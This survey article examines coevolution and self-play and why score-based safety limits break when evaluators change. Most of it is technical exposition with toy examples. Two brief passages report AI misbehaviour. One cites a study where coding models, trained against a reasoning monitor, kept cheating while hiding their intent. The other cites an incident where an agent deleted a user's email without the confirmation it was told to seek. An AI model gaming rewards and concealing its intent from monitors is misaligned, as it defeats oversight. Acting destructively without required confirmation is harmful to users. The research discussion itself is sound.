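# Moving objectives in coevolution and self-play, and the problem of defining safety

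## Background: fitness, opponents and safety specifications

In computing, coevolution is a form of automated search in which each candidate solution's score depends on other candidates that are changing at the same time. In self-play, a related method, a learning system trains against copies or earlier versions of itself. Researchers have applied these methods to sorting algorithms, board games, robot controllers, network defence and, more recently, language models. Unlike ordinary optimisation, both methods score candidates against a standard that changes during the process, which makes a rising score hard to interpret. A safety limit is also hard to state, because the most convenient kind, a threshold on the score, refers to opponents that may be gone by the next round.

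### Scoring by other candidates

An evolutionary algorithm starts with a population of candidates, often random, and repeats three steps. A fitness function gives each candidate a numerical score. Selection removes the low scorers or gives them a smaller chance of reproducing. Variation then creates the next population by randomly changing copies of the survivors (mutation) and combining pieces of two survivors (recombination). After many rounds, most of the population tends to score well.

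In a standard evolutionary algorithm, a programmer writes the fitness function before the run, and a given candidate would get the same score in round 5 as in round 5,000, apart from noise. Coevolution replaces that function with encounters, and *evaluator* here means whatever produces the score: an opponent, a set of tests, a problem-setter or a judge. In *Rules of Engagement*, Cartlidge (2004) counts a process as coevolution only if the opponents adapt in return. By this definition, a player that meets a fixed list of opponents, or random opponents that never adapt, is still undergoing ordinary evolution.

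In the simplest arrangement, the members of a single population play each other. This is the evolutionary form of self-play. In machine learning, self-play more often means training a single neural network by adjusting its parameters step by step as it plays against copies of itself. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that became one of the best players in the world, learned this way.

With two populations, the candidates in each evaluate those in the other. Researchers call the two sides hosts and parasites, or learners and tests. *Adversarial Genetic Programming for Cyber Security* (O'Reilly, Toutouh and colleagues, 2020) simulates attacks on computer networks and calls them attacks and defences. A learner gains when it passes a test, and the test gains when the learner fails. Playing every member of one side against every member of the other takes N² encounters per round for populations of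 size N, so designers usually run fewer. Two defences may then be scored against different attacks, which makes any ranking of them a noisy estimate.

Cooperative coevolution also uses several populations, but each supplies one part of a larger solution, such as one section of a factory schedule. A part scores well when the assembled solution does, so no part gains from another's failure. The evaluation of each part still changes as the other parts change.

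### Subjective and objective fitness

Write g(x, y) for the result when candidate x meets evaluator y, with 1 for a win or a pass and 0 for a loss. Let Yₜ be the set of evaluators present at time t. The *subjective fitness* of x at that time is

Sₜ(x) = the average of g(x, y) over all y in Yₜ.

This is the number that selection uses. *Objective fitness* has the same form, with a set Y* that the training process never changes:

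O(x) = the average of g(x, y) over all y in Y*.

Here, "objective" means only that the set of opponents, Y*, is fixed. A fixed panel of tennis opponents who all happen to be right-handed, an example of Cartlidge's, meets the definition, but it would overrate a player who had learned to beat right-handers and little else. Designers also sometimes use a candidate's worst or median result instead of the average.

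A small constructed example shows how the two measures can differ. Suppose Y* contains all four possible tests, a, b, c and d. Candidate P passes a, b and c, so its objective fitness is 3/4. Candidate Q passes c and d, so its objective fitness is 1/2. The tests also evolve, and a test does well when the current learner fails it.

| Round | Tests in use | Score of P | Score of Q | Selection keeps | Its objective fitness |
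|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c, d | 1/2 | 1 | Q | 1/2 |
| 2 | a, b | 1 | 0 | P | 3/4 |
| 3 | d | 0 | 1 | Q | 1/2 |

If P was the current candidate before round 1, the switch to Q doubles the score from 1/2 to 1 while objective fitness falls from 3/4 to 1/2. Q fails a and b, so those tests replace the current ones, and P returns if variation produces it again. P fails only d, so d becomes the next test. Rounds 2 and 3 can then repeat for as long as the run lasts, and every replacement looks like an improvement from 0 to 1. A candidate that passed all four tests would end the alternation, but variation may never produce one.

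In *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, Watson and Pollack (2001) made the same distinction between a player's perceived performance and its performance by an external metric, and built simple number games to study it. According to Noble's lecture notes, *Co-evolutionary Design II*, competition lowered objective fitness in one of these games, and random drift does not explain the fall.

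When Y* is small enough to use, an experimenter can calculate how far apart the two measures are. *A comparison of evaluation methods in coevolution* (2019) takes the average over all possible test cases as objective fitness and computes its correlation with the subjective score. That correlation is always 1 under an ordinary fixed fitness function, but under coevolution it has to be measured. *Coevolutionary intransitivity in games* (2015) points out that the gap changes during a run, so one measurement may not be enough. An engineer who found early in a run that the score overstated quality by a tenth could not simply subtract a tenth from later scores.

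The usual graph of fitness over time is also hard to interpret. When the curve rises, one population may have improved at the expense of the other, or both may have got worse at different rates. Cartlidge even denies that the points on such a graph measure the same variable.

### Why use a moving evaluator

Coevolution is often used because nobody can write a good fixed fitness function for the problem. For example, it is difficult to define "tennis ability" as a formula but easy to record who won a match. *Competition, Coevolution and the Game of Tag*, which extends earlier work on noughts and crosses to a game of chasing and evading, presents as its key insight that competition alone can test fitness, even where no expert player exists to serve as a standard. The handbook chapter *Coevolutionary Principles* describes coevolutionary algorithms as methods for problems where no evaluation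 function is present or known.

The other attraction is that the difficulty can keep pace with the learner. A chess player who always loses to grandmasters or always beats beginners learns nothing from the scores. Noble lists the hoped-for benefits as a target that is reachable, relevant and moving. A moving target also helps a search escape local optima, which are solutions that no small change improves although better ones exist elsewhere. Once much of a population settles on such a solution, opponents that exploit its weakness begin to score well, and the solution's own score falls.

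The best-known demonstration is *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure* (Hillis, 1990), which searched for short sorting networks. A sorting network is a fixed sequence of steps that sorts any input, where each step compares two items and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. For 16 items, the human record fell from 65 steps in 1962 to 63 in 1964, then to 62 and 60 in 1969. The 60-step network, by Green, still held the record in 1990.

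Hillis first ran ordinary evolution with 65,536 networks for up to 5,000 generations. Each network's score was the share of sample inputs it sorted correctly, and the better half of the population reproduced. The best network had 65 steps. Hillis saw two problems. The population got stuck on decent solutions, and after a few generations almost every viable network passed almost every test, so most of the testing gave no information.

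He then let the tests evolve as parasites. Each parasite was a group of 10 to 20 inputs, scored by how many of them the network at the same place on a grid failed to sort. The networks were scored against the parasites in turn, and both reproduced by the same kind of procedure. These runs were faster and consistently better, and the best network had 61 steps, one more than Green's.

The result is good, though qualified, evidence that coevolving tests can help. Hillis seeded the population with the 32 opening steps that most of the best known networks share, so the search did not start from scratch, and he called the results preliminary. Sorting networks are also unusually easy to check. A network that sorts every sequence of zeros and ones sorts everything, so testing 2¹⁶ (65,536) inputs is enough to establish whether a 16-item network is correct. According to Cartlidge, Hillis tracked progress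 by running the best network of each generation through the complete set. The parasites supplied the selection pressure, and this fixed test, separate from the coevolution, showed whether the networks could sort. No such complete set of tests is available for a poker strategy or a robot controller.

The literature describes several common ways that coevolution fails. In *cycling*, the population returns to strategies it has already tried, even though each step looks like an improvement. This typically happens because the contest is intransitive, as in rock-paper-scissors, where rock beats scissors and scissors beats paper, but paper beats rock. In *forgetting*, candidates lose the ability to handle an opponent or test that their ancestors had mastered, because it no longer appears in training. *Disengagement* occurs when one side becomes so much stronger that the scores no longer distinguish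 candidates and selection becomes random. A *mediocre stable state* is an equilibrium in which no side gains by changing, although performance is poor by an outside measure. It can involve *collusion*, in which the learner and evaluator put little pressure on each other, without any intention or communication.

*Codynamic Fitness Landscapes of Coevolutionary Minimal Substrates* (2014) attributes all such failures to uncertainty about whether progress in subjective fitness implies progress in objective fitness.

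### What a safety specification can attach to

A safety specification is a rule, fixed before a search or training run begins, about which outcomes are unacceptable and how to recognise them. When a system pursues a stated goal, the natural first question is whether that goal is acceptable. An evolutionary search has no goal of its own to examine, and any purpose belongs to the people who set it up. The search mutates candidates at random, gives each a numerical score, and copies those that score high.

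Cartlidge argues that the extinction of a species in nature is neither good nor bad, because there is no measure of success beyond survival. A computer scientist solving a problem does have some notion of better and worse, even if it is hard to define. In his view, a researcher who starts a simulation just to see what happens has no basis for being disappointed by the result. By the same reasoning, a researcher has no basis for alarm unless somebody has decided beforehand what would count as harm and where to look for it.

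A safety specification can apply to at least four things. Suppose an operator evolves attacks and defences on a simulated network and wants a defence to install on a real one. A rule about the score could forbid installing any defence that stops fewer than 95 per cent of the current attacks. A rule about what the run produces could require the finished defence to stop every attack on a list drawn up last year, and forbid any working attack program from leaving the laboratory. A rule about the course of the run could forbid candidates from sending traffic outside the simulation at any point, and end the experiment at the first breach. A rule about effects in the world could require, for example, that no legitimate customer loses service after installation.

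These rules can conflict. A defence that blocks all traffic stops every current attack and every attack on the list, and may have behaved impeccably throughout the run, but it also cuts off every customer. Conversely, a run might let an attack through halfway and still end with an excellent defence. The score takes the least effort to check because the training process already computes it. Effects take the most effort to check and sometimes appear only after the damage is done.

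Work on safe optimisation formalises some of these rules. *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez, 2021) describes its aim as avoiding the evaluation of candidates that could cause an irrecoverable loss, such as a broken machine or a threat to life. *Are Evolutionary Algorithms Safe Optimizers?* (Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez, 2022) defines the problem as maximising y(x) = f(x) + ε subject to y(x) ≥ h, where f is an unknown function, ε is measurement noise and h is a known threshold. Every evaluation below h is unsafe, and a *safety budget* limits how many unsafe evaluations the run may make, often to zero. The run stops when the budget runs out.

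In one study that searched for patterns of electrical stimulation to restore movement in rats with spinal cord injuries, trying a bad setting could set back an animal's recovery. An ordinary constraint in optimisation is much milder, because the search can violate it any number of times and only waste effort.

In this formulation, the threshold applies to the score and the budget applies to the run as a whole. In the rat study, the score also measured a physical quantity, the activity of leg muscles, so a single number could serve for several kinds of rule. This depends on f staying the same function from the first evaluation to the last. One of the evolutionary methods that Kim and colleagues test relies directly on this assumption. It rejects a new candidate if the most similar candidate already evaluated was unsafe, which makes sense only if old results remain valid.

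Other papers start from what the process produces. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) argues that open-ended search, which keeps generating new things without settling on a final answer, has its own safety problems, chiefly whether anyone can predictably control its creativity. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) assigns each product A a harm h(A), where h is not the threshold used above. It defines the product's risk at time t as the harm an observer would expect given everything seen up to t. A product is acceptably safe if its risk is at most a small number ε. Certification fails when one product passes and a later one exceeds ε, so a single inspection does not show that the rest of the run is safe.

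This is a position paper, and the definition does not measure anything by itself, but it shows that an inspector would need to see later products as they appear and have a harm function from outside the process. Sheth and colleagues also cite a reported incident that illustrates the difference between a rule about conduct and the harm it was meant to prevent. A user told an AI agent to ask for confirmation before acting. When the agent's working memory filled up, the software condensed it and dropped that instruction, and the agent began deleting the user's email.

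## Why a safety limit tied to a score fails when the evaluator changes

A rule such as "accept only candidates that score at least T" needs a value for T, which has to come from observation. An engineer scores a batch of candidates against the evaluators present at the time, observes their behaviour, and finds a number that separates the acceptable candidates from the unacceptable ones. The argument against relying on that number later in the run has three premises.

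1. The engineer chose T by looking at scores that one particular set of evaluators produced.
2. A score depends on the evaluators as well as on the candidate, so a candidate that behaves in the same way can score differently against another set.
3. Coevolution and self-play replace the evaluators during the run.

A score of T in a later round may therefore correspond to behaviour that the engineer never saw, or saw and rejected. The limit may still work by luck, or because something else keeps the score linked to behaviour, but the original inspection is no longer a reason to expect that.

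The second and third premises follow from the way coevolution scores candidates. Shi, Xie and Li (2025) write in *Governing Strategic Dynamics* that as opponents drift, "the fitness scale itself changes", and that even the ranking of candidates can change drastically. Their paper does not discuss safety limits, so the first premise and the conclusion are inferences from their account of scoring.

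### A limit on rock, paper and scissors

A constructed example shows how badly the limit can fail. Rock, paper and scissors are three strategies in a population. A win scores 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. Scissors is defined as harmful and the other two as harmless. The safety limit accepts any strategy with an average score of at least 0.6.

| Population | Rock scores | Paper scores | Scissors scores | Accepted |
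|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% rock, 10% paper, 10% scissors | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Paper |
| 10% rock, 80% paper, 10% scissors | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.85 | Scissors |

In the first population, paper beats the 80 per cent who play rock and draws with the 10 per cent who play paper, so it scores 0.80 + 0.05 = 0.85. The limit looks well chosen, because it accepts a harmless strategy and rejects the harmful one, scissors, by a wide margin. In the second population, the same limit accepts only scissors, although scissors has not changed.

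If r, p and s are the shares of rock, paper and scissors, then scissors scores p + s/2, which equals 0.5 + (p − r)/2. It passes whenever paper's share exceeds rock's by at least 20 percentage points. A stricter threshold does not help. At 0.9, every strategy in both populations would fail, but scissors would still pass in a population made up entirely of paper, where it scores 1. Monitoring the population's average score does not help either, because every win is another player's loss and the average is always 0.5.

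Selection can produce this shift by itself. Suppose we start from the first population, and each strategy's share in the next round is proportional to its current share times its score. After three rounds, rock and paper each have about half the population and scissors has 0.7 per cent. After four rounds, paper has 75 per cent, and scissors passes the limit with a score of 0.75. After five, paper has 93 per cent and only scissors passes. Scissors, the harmful strategy, passes because paper, the harmless one, has spread. An operator tracking each strategy's share would have seen scissors almost disappear just before it passed the limit.

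The closest published precedent concerns ratings. Elo, the rating system used in chess, predicts the chance that one player beats another from the difference between their ratings. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues point out in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) that adding many copies of an opponent that a player beats inflates the player's Elo rating. The two populations in the table contain the same three strategies but different numbers of copies of each. According to *Deviation Ratings* (2025), neither Elo nor a plain average of payoffs is *clone-invariant*, so adding copies of a strategy can change either one.

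Real systems can behave this way too. Balduzzi and colleagues reanalyse results for Go programs, including a version of AlphaGo with a value network, another with a policy network, and an older program called Zen. The value version won 70 per cent of its games against the policy version, the policy version won all of its games against Zen, and Zen won 60 per cent of its games against the value version. The value version would therefore win 64 per cent of its games against a mix of 80 per cent policy version and 20 per cent Zen, but 46 per cent if those proportions were reversed. A safety limit that required a minimum score of 0.6 would accept the value version when tested against the first mix and reject it when tested against the second.

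Balduzzi and colleagues propose Nash averaging, a rating that copies of a strategy cannot distort. It weights opponents by an equilibrium of the game between them. In rock, paper, scissors, each strategy gets a weight of one third, and all three score 0.5. This score does not change when the population shifts, but no threshold on it can separate scissors from the others. Harm in the example is unrelated to playing strength, so a better measure of strength cannot detect it.

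The reversal in the table can happen only in an intransitive game. If stronger players always beat weaker ones, the candidates rank in the same order against every population, apart from ties. But their scores still change with the population, and a middling player might score 0.9 against novices and 0.1 against experts. *Coevolutionary intransitivity in games* gives an example where one of five players wins all four of its games, and the results do not show whether it played well or the others played badly. How well a player must play to reach a limit on such a score depends on the other players, as with a pass mark in an exam graded against the rest of the class.

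Scores can sometimes be measured from a fixed reference. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) notes that Elo ratings are relative, since adding the same constant to all of them changes no prediction. The experiments used boards small enough for an existing program, MoHex, to play perfectly, and set MoHex's rating at zero. A minimum rating defined against MoHex would represent the same standard of play throughout training, but few other tasks have a perfect player to compare with.

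### Four ways the link breaks

Grouping the evaluators by kind turns subjective fitness from a plain average into a weighted sum,

Sₜ(x) = Σ wₜ(y) · g(x, y),

where wₜ(y) is the share of evaluators of kind y. The link between score and behaviour can break in either factor, and the four cases below correspond to failures that the coevolution literature already describes. The effect on a safety limit is in each case an inference from that literature.

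**The reference population drifts.** The same kinds of evaluator remain, but their weights change, as in the table above. In an intransitive game, the weights tend to cycle. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) points out that agents training in such games should get stronger, "but against whom is unclear". A limit on the score likewise leaves unclear which population the score is measured against. Cycling makes this harder to notice, because the limit separates harmful from harmless again whenever the population returns to mostly rock, and occasional checks may happen to fall in those phases.

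*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) gives the fullest account of drift and treats it as an advantage. It defines an *autocurriculum* as a series of challenges that interacting learners generate for one another. A challenge is a change in the value of one policy relative to others, where a policy is a learner's way of choosing actions. When one player in a two-player contest changes strategy, the best reply changes too, and the second player has to learn the new reply. Once it has, the first may change strategy again.

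Leibo and colleagues share the hope that a moving target helps learners escape local optima, but they admit that nothing guarantees new challenges. In a game like rock, paper, scissors, the same few challenges can recur forever, even if the learners carry out their strategies differently each time. The changes in relative value that drive the learning also spoil the calibration of a safety limit, so an engineer who held every score steady to protect the limit would remove the reason for training against other learners.

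**The score stops distinguishing between candidates.** This is called disengagement, and it means g(x, y) is the same for every candidate. O'Reilly and colleagues note that the opponents can be either too weak or too strong. The two cases have different consequences for a safety limit. Suppose a rule accepts any network defence that stops 95 per cent of current attacks. If the attacks become overwhelming, every defence fails and none is accepted, which is inconvenient but safe unless somebody lowers the threshold to get a result. If the attacks become feeble, every defence scores 1 and is accepted.

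The second case gets worse with time, because the defences keep changing at random without affecting the score. *Substitution of the Fittest* (2021) reports that disengagement is more likely when the problem favours one side, so an operator may be able to judge the risk before the run starts.

**The candidate shapes its evaluator.** The future weights then depend on what the candidate does now. If the two settle into a pattern that suits both, the result is collusion or a mediocre stable state. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys cases where language models earn high scores without doing what their designers wanted. It proposes that one cause is co-adaptation, in which a model and its evaluator often converge on shared blind spots instead of removing them.

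Wang and colleagues' clearest example is a study by Baker and colleagues of models that wrote code. A monitor that read the models' written reasoning detected cheating better than one that saw only their actions. Once the monitor's verdict became part of training, models could learn to keep cheating while leaving the intention out of their reasoning. A rule that accepted any model below a certain level of suspicion would have been sound before that training, but afterwards it would have accepted models that had learned to hide their cheating. Wang and colleagues also cite evidence that repeatedly updating the evaluator can reduce exploitation under some conditions, so a changing evaluator is not always worse than a fixed one.

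**Tests that gave the score its meaning disappear.** When the weight on one kind of opponent falls to zero, the score no longer contains any information about that kind. The resulting failure is called forgetting. Suppose every defence stops a certain old attack, so the attack never scores and dies out of the population. Mutation can then remove the protection against it without lowering the score. When the engineer chose the 95 per cent limit, a defence needed some protection against that attack to pass. Now a defence can pass without any, even though people outside the laboratory may still have the attack.

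Drift can eliminate a strategy entirely. In the run described above, scissors falls to 0.7 per cent of the population, which is less than one individual in a population of 100. If scissors dies out and a mutation later brings it back, it will meet a population that has had no selection pressure to keep a defence against it. Leibo and colleagues describe the same danger in self-play, where long-extinct traits can return if a newer generation has lost the ability to beat an older one.

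Some forgetting is harmless. Leibo and colleagues recall that AlphaGo Zero, a Go program trained by self-play, rediscovered several standard sequences known to human experts and later dropped some of them in favour of new variations. They presume that the program had found the discarded moves inferior. But if the opponents that would reveal the difference are gone, we can't tell from a training score whether a program has dropped a bad habit or lost a protection.

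### The objection from Goodhart's law

This failure could be seen as just an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. That is partly fair, because the standard treatment of the law uses the same kind of rule. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes a regulator who cares about a goal G(s) but can observe only a proxy M(s), and who permits every state s for which M(s) ≥ c. It distinguishes four ways this goes wrong.

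In the *regressional* type, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for high noise. If goal and noise both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, a state with a proxy value of 4 has an expected goal value of only 2. In the *extremal* type, selection pushes the system into a region where the relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. The *causal* type arises when the regulator's intervention changes that relation, and the *adversarial* type when another agent with different goals changes it.

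The first two types do not describe the rock-paper-scissors case, because its scores have no noise and nobody has pushed scissors to an extreme. A fixed proxy also keeps the set of permitted states the same throughout the run, so an inspector could in principle check it once. With a changing evaluator, the permitted set is {x : Sₜ(x) ≥ T}, which depends on the time t. A forbidden candidate can therefore become permitted without changing.

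The remedies also differ. Against a fixed proxy, an engineer can stop optimising earlier or allow for the expected shortfall, which in the regressional example is half the measured value. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that whether over-optimising is merely useless or actually harmful depends on the tail of the distribution of discrepancies between measure and goal, that is, on how often very large discrepancies occur. An engineer who knew that distribution would know how far to trust the measure. When the evaluators change, the distribution may change too, and the candidate's score can keep changing after work on the candidate stops, because its opponents are still learning.

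The causal and adversarial types come much closer. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a regulator who uses a model of wind speeds to choose sites for windmills, then builds so many that they alter the wind. On this broad reading, a safety limit that fails because training has changed the evaluators is a Goodhart effect. The label is harmless as long as nobody infers from it that a more accurate proxy or gentler optimisation of the candidate would be enough to prevent the failure.

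Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, extends the analysis to several agents. He defines a multi-agent failure as one in which an agent that can do well in some circumstances acts against its own interests because of what other agents do. No malice is necessary. He lists five kinds:

- accidental steering, where agents together push a system somewhere that at least one of them did not anticipate;
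- coordination failure, where agents with compatible goals get in each other's way;
- adversarial optimisation, where one agent exploits gaps in another's model of the world;
- input spoofing and filtering, where an agent plants false evidence or hides true evidence;
- goal co-option, where an agent tampers with the system that another runs on.

In one model of accidental steering, each agent i controls and measures its own quantity xᵢ. The shared benefit is a + Σxᵢ while the total stays at or below a threshold, and a − Σxᵢ above it. Suppose three fishing fleets share a threshold of 10. If each catches 3, the total is 9 and the benefit is a + 9. If each raises its catch to 4, the total is 12 and the benefit falls to a − 12, even though every fleet's own figure has improved. Whether a limit of 4 per fleet is safe therefore depends on how much the other fleets catch.

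In Manheim's model, a catch of 4 is always recorded as 4, but its consequences depend on the other players. The reverse is true in the rock-paper-scissors game, where we assume that scissors always has the same consequences and only its score depends on the other players. In both cases, a limit calibrated in one situation can fail in another, and a real system could have both problems at once.

Manheim also cites two simple pricing programs on Amazon that reacted to each other until an ordinary biology book was priced at tens of millions of dollars. A cap set as a multiple of the rival's price would have risen with that price, while a cap in dollars would have stayed fixed.

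Manheim argues from toy models and examples and reports no experiments. His most relevant remark is an aside about a problem he leaves out of the five kinds, in which a system's own outputs help to validate it. If a program predicts more crime in a district, more police go there, they find more crime, and the new figures confirm the prediction. Manheim thinks this is particularly likely in systems trained by self-play, where incorrect feedback can reinforce the system's mistakes. He also notes that a then-recent paper by Leibo on using competition to encourage more complex models did not engage with the safety literature.

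### The objection from distribution shift

A second objection is that any model can fail on data unlike its training data, and that a new set of opponents is just another such *distribution shift*. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) draws two relevant distinctions. A shift is exogenous if its causes lie outside the model, as when a hospital's patients get older, and endogenous if using the model causes it. A shift is a covariate shift if only the inputs change, and a concept shift if the relation between inputs and outcomes changes.

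The failure of a score limit is an endogenous concept shift, meaning that the training process itself changes the relation between a score and the behaviour behind it. The objection therefore classifies the failure correctly. The problem is the usual response to a shift, which is to collect fresh data and retrain or recalibrate. *Performative Prediction* (2020), which introduced the formal study of models that change what they predict, describes frequent retraining as the normal practice when people overlook that the model itself is causing the shift.

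Recalibrating the rule can leave it wrong again when the population changes. An engineer who looked at the second population in the table might reverse the rule and reject everything that scores above 0.6. This correctly excludes scissors and accepts the two harmless strategies. But when the population cycles back to mostly rock, the new rule rejects paper and accepts scissors. Each version of the rule is right for the population that the engineer last inspected. In *The challenge of accurate evaluation*, De Jong makes a related point about progress: if opponents merely change over time, nothing guarantees that the learner improves overall.

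Repeated retraining converges in some settings, and research on performative prediction has identified what it converges to. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) uses D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. A model is *performatively stable* if it has the lowest expected loss on its own distribution, D(θ), so retraining would leave it unchanged. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model, with parameters θ′, would have a lower expected loss on D(θ′). In general, neither property implies the other.

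One of their examples shows the difference. Let the loss be z(θ² + 1), where z is the data, and let the average of z after deployment be √(1 + θ) (their formula with both constants set to 1). A model with θ = 0 produces an average z of 1. For that distribution the expected loss is θ² + 1, which is lowest at θ = 0, so the model is stable, with a loss of 1. A model with θ = −0.5 would produce an average z of about 0.71 and a loss of about 0.88. Retraining never reaches it, because θ = −0.5 has a higher loss on the data the engineer currently has.

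A mediocre stable state has the same structure. A limit recalibrated there would stop moving, and an operator could easily take that as a sign of safety. The guarantee that retraining reaches a stable point depends on the loss and the distribution map being well behaved, roughly meaning that small changes to the model have small effects on the data. Rock, paper, scissors gives no such guarantee if players switch to the single best reply, because the best replies form a cycle.

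Kehrenberg and colleagues also point out that the basic theory has no memory, so the environment responds to each model as if it were the first ever deployed. Coevolving populations, however, are shaped by their history. The same candidate may face different opponents in two runs, depending on which strategies arose earlier and which died out, so an engineer cannot simply reuse a threshold that worked in the first run for the second.

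## Controlled experiments on cycling and forgetting

When a candidate passes a safety test in round 50, that result is evidence about its descendants in round 500 only if they have kept whatever made the candidate pass. The experiments closest to this question use simple games and simulated robots. They examine whether an ability present at one stage of a run is still there later. None includes a safety test, so applying their results to safety testing is an inference.

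### An intransitive game with an outside yardstick

In the number games that Watson and Pollack devised, a player is a pair of numbers, and mutation moves it to a nearby pair. Higher numbers are better, so an experimenter can check for real improvement without looking at who won. Funes and Pujals, in *Dynamic Properties of Minimal Algorithms for Coevolution*, give the rule for the intransitive version. Two players compare only the number on which they are closer, and the higher value wins. In symbols, (x₁, y₁) beats (x₂, y₂) if

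|x₁ − x₂| < |y₁ − y₂| and x₁ > x₂, or |x₁ − x₂| > |y₁ − y₂| and y₁ > y₂.

Suppose a run starts with (1, 6), which has a sum of 7, and replaces the current player whenever a newcomer beats it.

| Current player | Newcomer | Gap in first number | Gap in second number | Why the newcomer wins | Newcomer's sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 6) | (2, 4) | 1 | 2 | 2 > 1 on the first | 6 |
| (2, 4) | (4, 5) | 2 | 1 | 5 > 4 on the second | 9 |
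| (4, 5) | (1, 6) | 3 | 1 | 6 > 5 on the second | 7 |

After three wins in a row, the run is back where it began, and the first of those wins lowered the sum. A player that is higher on both numbers always beats its opponent, so a win can be misleading only when each player is higher on one number. Watson and Pollack also report that strategies with several dimensions can cause oscillation even without intransitivity.

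A safety test could require the first number to be at least 2. The players (2, 4) and (4, 5) would both pass. An engineer who saw two passes and an unbroken series of wins might stop testing, but the next winner, (1, 6), would fail.

An intransitive game can still lead to progress. Funes and Pujals analyse the simplest possible procedure, which keeps one player, mutates it at random and accepts the mutant if it wins. They prove that the long-run outcome depends on the average of all the winning mutations. In the game above, with mutations drawn evenly from a disc of radius 1, half of the winning mutations lower the sum by an average of 0.35, and the other half raise it by an average of 0.85. The sum therefore rises by about 0.25 per accepted mutation on average, or roughly 250 after 1,000 replacements.

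Other rules for who beats whom give worse results. If the winning mutations average out to zero, the player wanders at random and keeps returning near its ancestors. Funes and Pujals also construct a deceptive game in which the winning mutations add up to a losing move. Each player beats the one before it, yet its chance of losing to any given early ancestor approaches one. Picking the best of many mutants fixes the deceptive case but doesn't stop the random wandering. Accepting only mutants that beat each of the last N players doesn't stop the wandering either. Funes and Pujals only sketch the proofs for these larger procedures.

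A safety test is affected by the average direction of change as well as by whether change occurs. In the standard intransitive game, both numbers tend to rise. A rule that the first number must be at least 2 will therefore fail occasionally early in the run and eventually hold for good, while a rule that neither number may exceed 100 will hold at first and eventually fail for good. Someone evolving robot controllers would not know the average winning mutation in advance, let alone which properties it improves.

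### Looking for lost abilities

Most applications have no equivalent of the sum, so researchers look for cycling by replaying contests from different stages of a run. Cliff and Miller introduced the standard method in 1995. The experimenter stores the best individual of each population in every generation. When the run ends, each stored champion from one population plays the opposing champions of its own generation and all earlier ones, and the experimenter shades a grid to show the results. In a run with steady progress, champions beat older opponents by wider margins, and the shading changes smoothly. In a run that cycles regularly, they beat recent opponents, lose to somewhat older ones and beat still older ones, which produces diagonal bands. Researchers call these grids CIAO plots, for "current individual against ancestral opponents".

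In *Co-evolving predator and prey robots*, Nolfi and Floreano extended the idea to a *master tournament*, in which every champion also plays opponents from later generations. Slides by Floreano and Mattiussi report that a master tournament between coevolved robots showed some progress in the first 20 generations, after which performance stayed flat or even fell. A test that a robot passed in generation 20 might thus have measured the best performance the run would ever reach.

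A full tournament between the champions of two populations over 500 generations takes 250,000 contests. Miconi and Channon cut this to 2,500 in *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures* by using only the champions of every tenth generation. In both populations, simulated creatures built from jointed blocks and controlled by neural networks competed against the other population for possession of a cube. The researchers searched the results for breakdowns, where a champion loses to an opponent that an earlier champion on its own side could beat.

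In one run, the only sampled champions from the first population that could beat the opponents from around generations 410 to 430 came from around generations 310 and 460. The ability existed about 100 generations before those opponents appeared, was missing from the champions that faced them, and returned after they had gone. If beating those opponents had been a safety requirement, a certificate issued at generation 310 would have been accurate at the time but wrong by the next sample. Sampling also misses short lapses. Miconi and Channon accept this because they are interested in long-term trends, but an operator who needs a safety property to hold at every moment could not accept it.

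The same grid could be used to check safety directly. One side would list safety tests instead of opponents, and an operator would run each stored champion through all of them. A single pass fills only one square, so the operator would need later champions' results on the same test to see whether the property lasted. The drawback is that the method as described runs after training ends, when an unsafe candidate may already have done its damage.

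The *dominance tournament* of Stanley and Miikkulainen needs less computation and keeps a much shorter list. The first champion goes on the list, and a later one joins only if it beats everyone already there. In the number game, (1, 6) opens the list and (2, 4) joins it. The next winner, (4, 5), beats (2, 4) but loses to (1, 6), so it is left off. When (1, 6) wins again, it is not added a second time. These three consecutive wins add only one entry, which fairly reflects how little the run achieved. Miconi and Channon caution that the method discards a great deal of information and that an unlisted earlier individual may still beat the latest entry.

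All of these methods keep only the best individual of each generation. In the block-creature run, the missing ability might have survived in a lower-ranked creature. In *A Population-Differential Method of Monitoring Success and Failure in Coevolution*, Bader-Natal and Pollack argue that records of champions alone cannot detect the common failures, and that the result also depends on how "best" is defined. They instead compare whole populations by averaging the results of every candidate against every test. For two populations of 25 over 256 generations, this raises the number of contests from about 65,500 to about 41 million.

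To use fewer resources, Bader-Natal and Pollack suggest storing only a window of recent generations and comparing the newest population with the oldest one in the window. They show that the choice of window affects the result. If the window were exactly as long as a cycle, the two populations would look alike and a monitor would detect no change. Averaging scores across the population can also hide a safety problem. If 24 of 25 candidates pass a test and one fails dangerously, the population scores 96 per cent, but the failing candidate's descendants could take over once the opponents change.

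### Two causes of the same pattern

Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, collected 22 published plots of champions against ancestral opponents. Eight showed smooth progress and four showed little change. The other ten looked like tartan, an irregular patchwork of rectangles, and none had the regular bands that Cliff and Miller had predicted for cycling. Some researchers had taken tartan as evidence of cycling, though. Cartlidge and Bullock tested that interpretation with three studies of rock, paper, scissors, where they could inspect the strategies directly.

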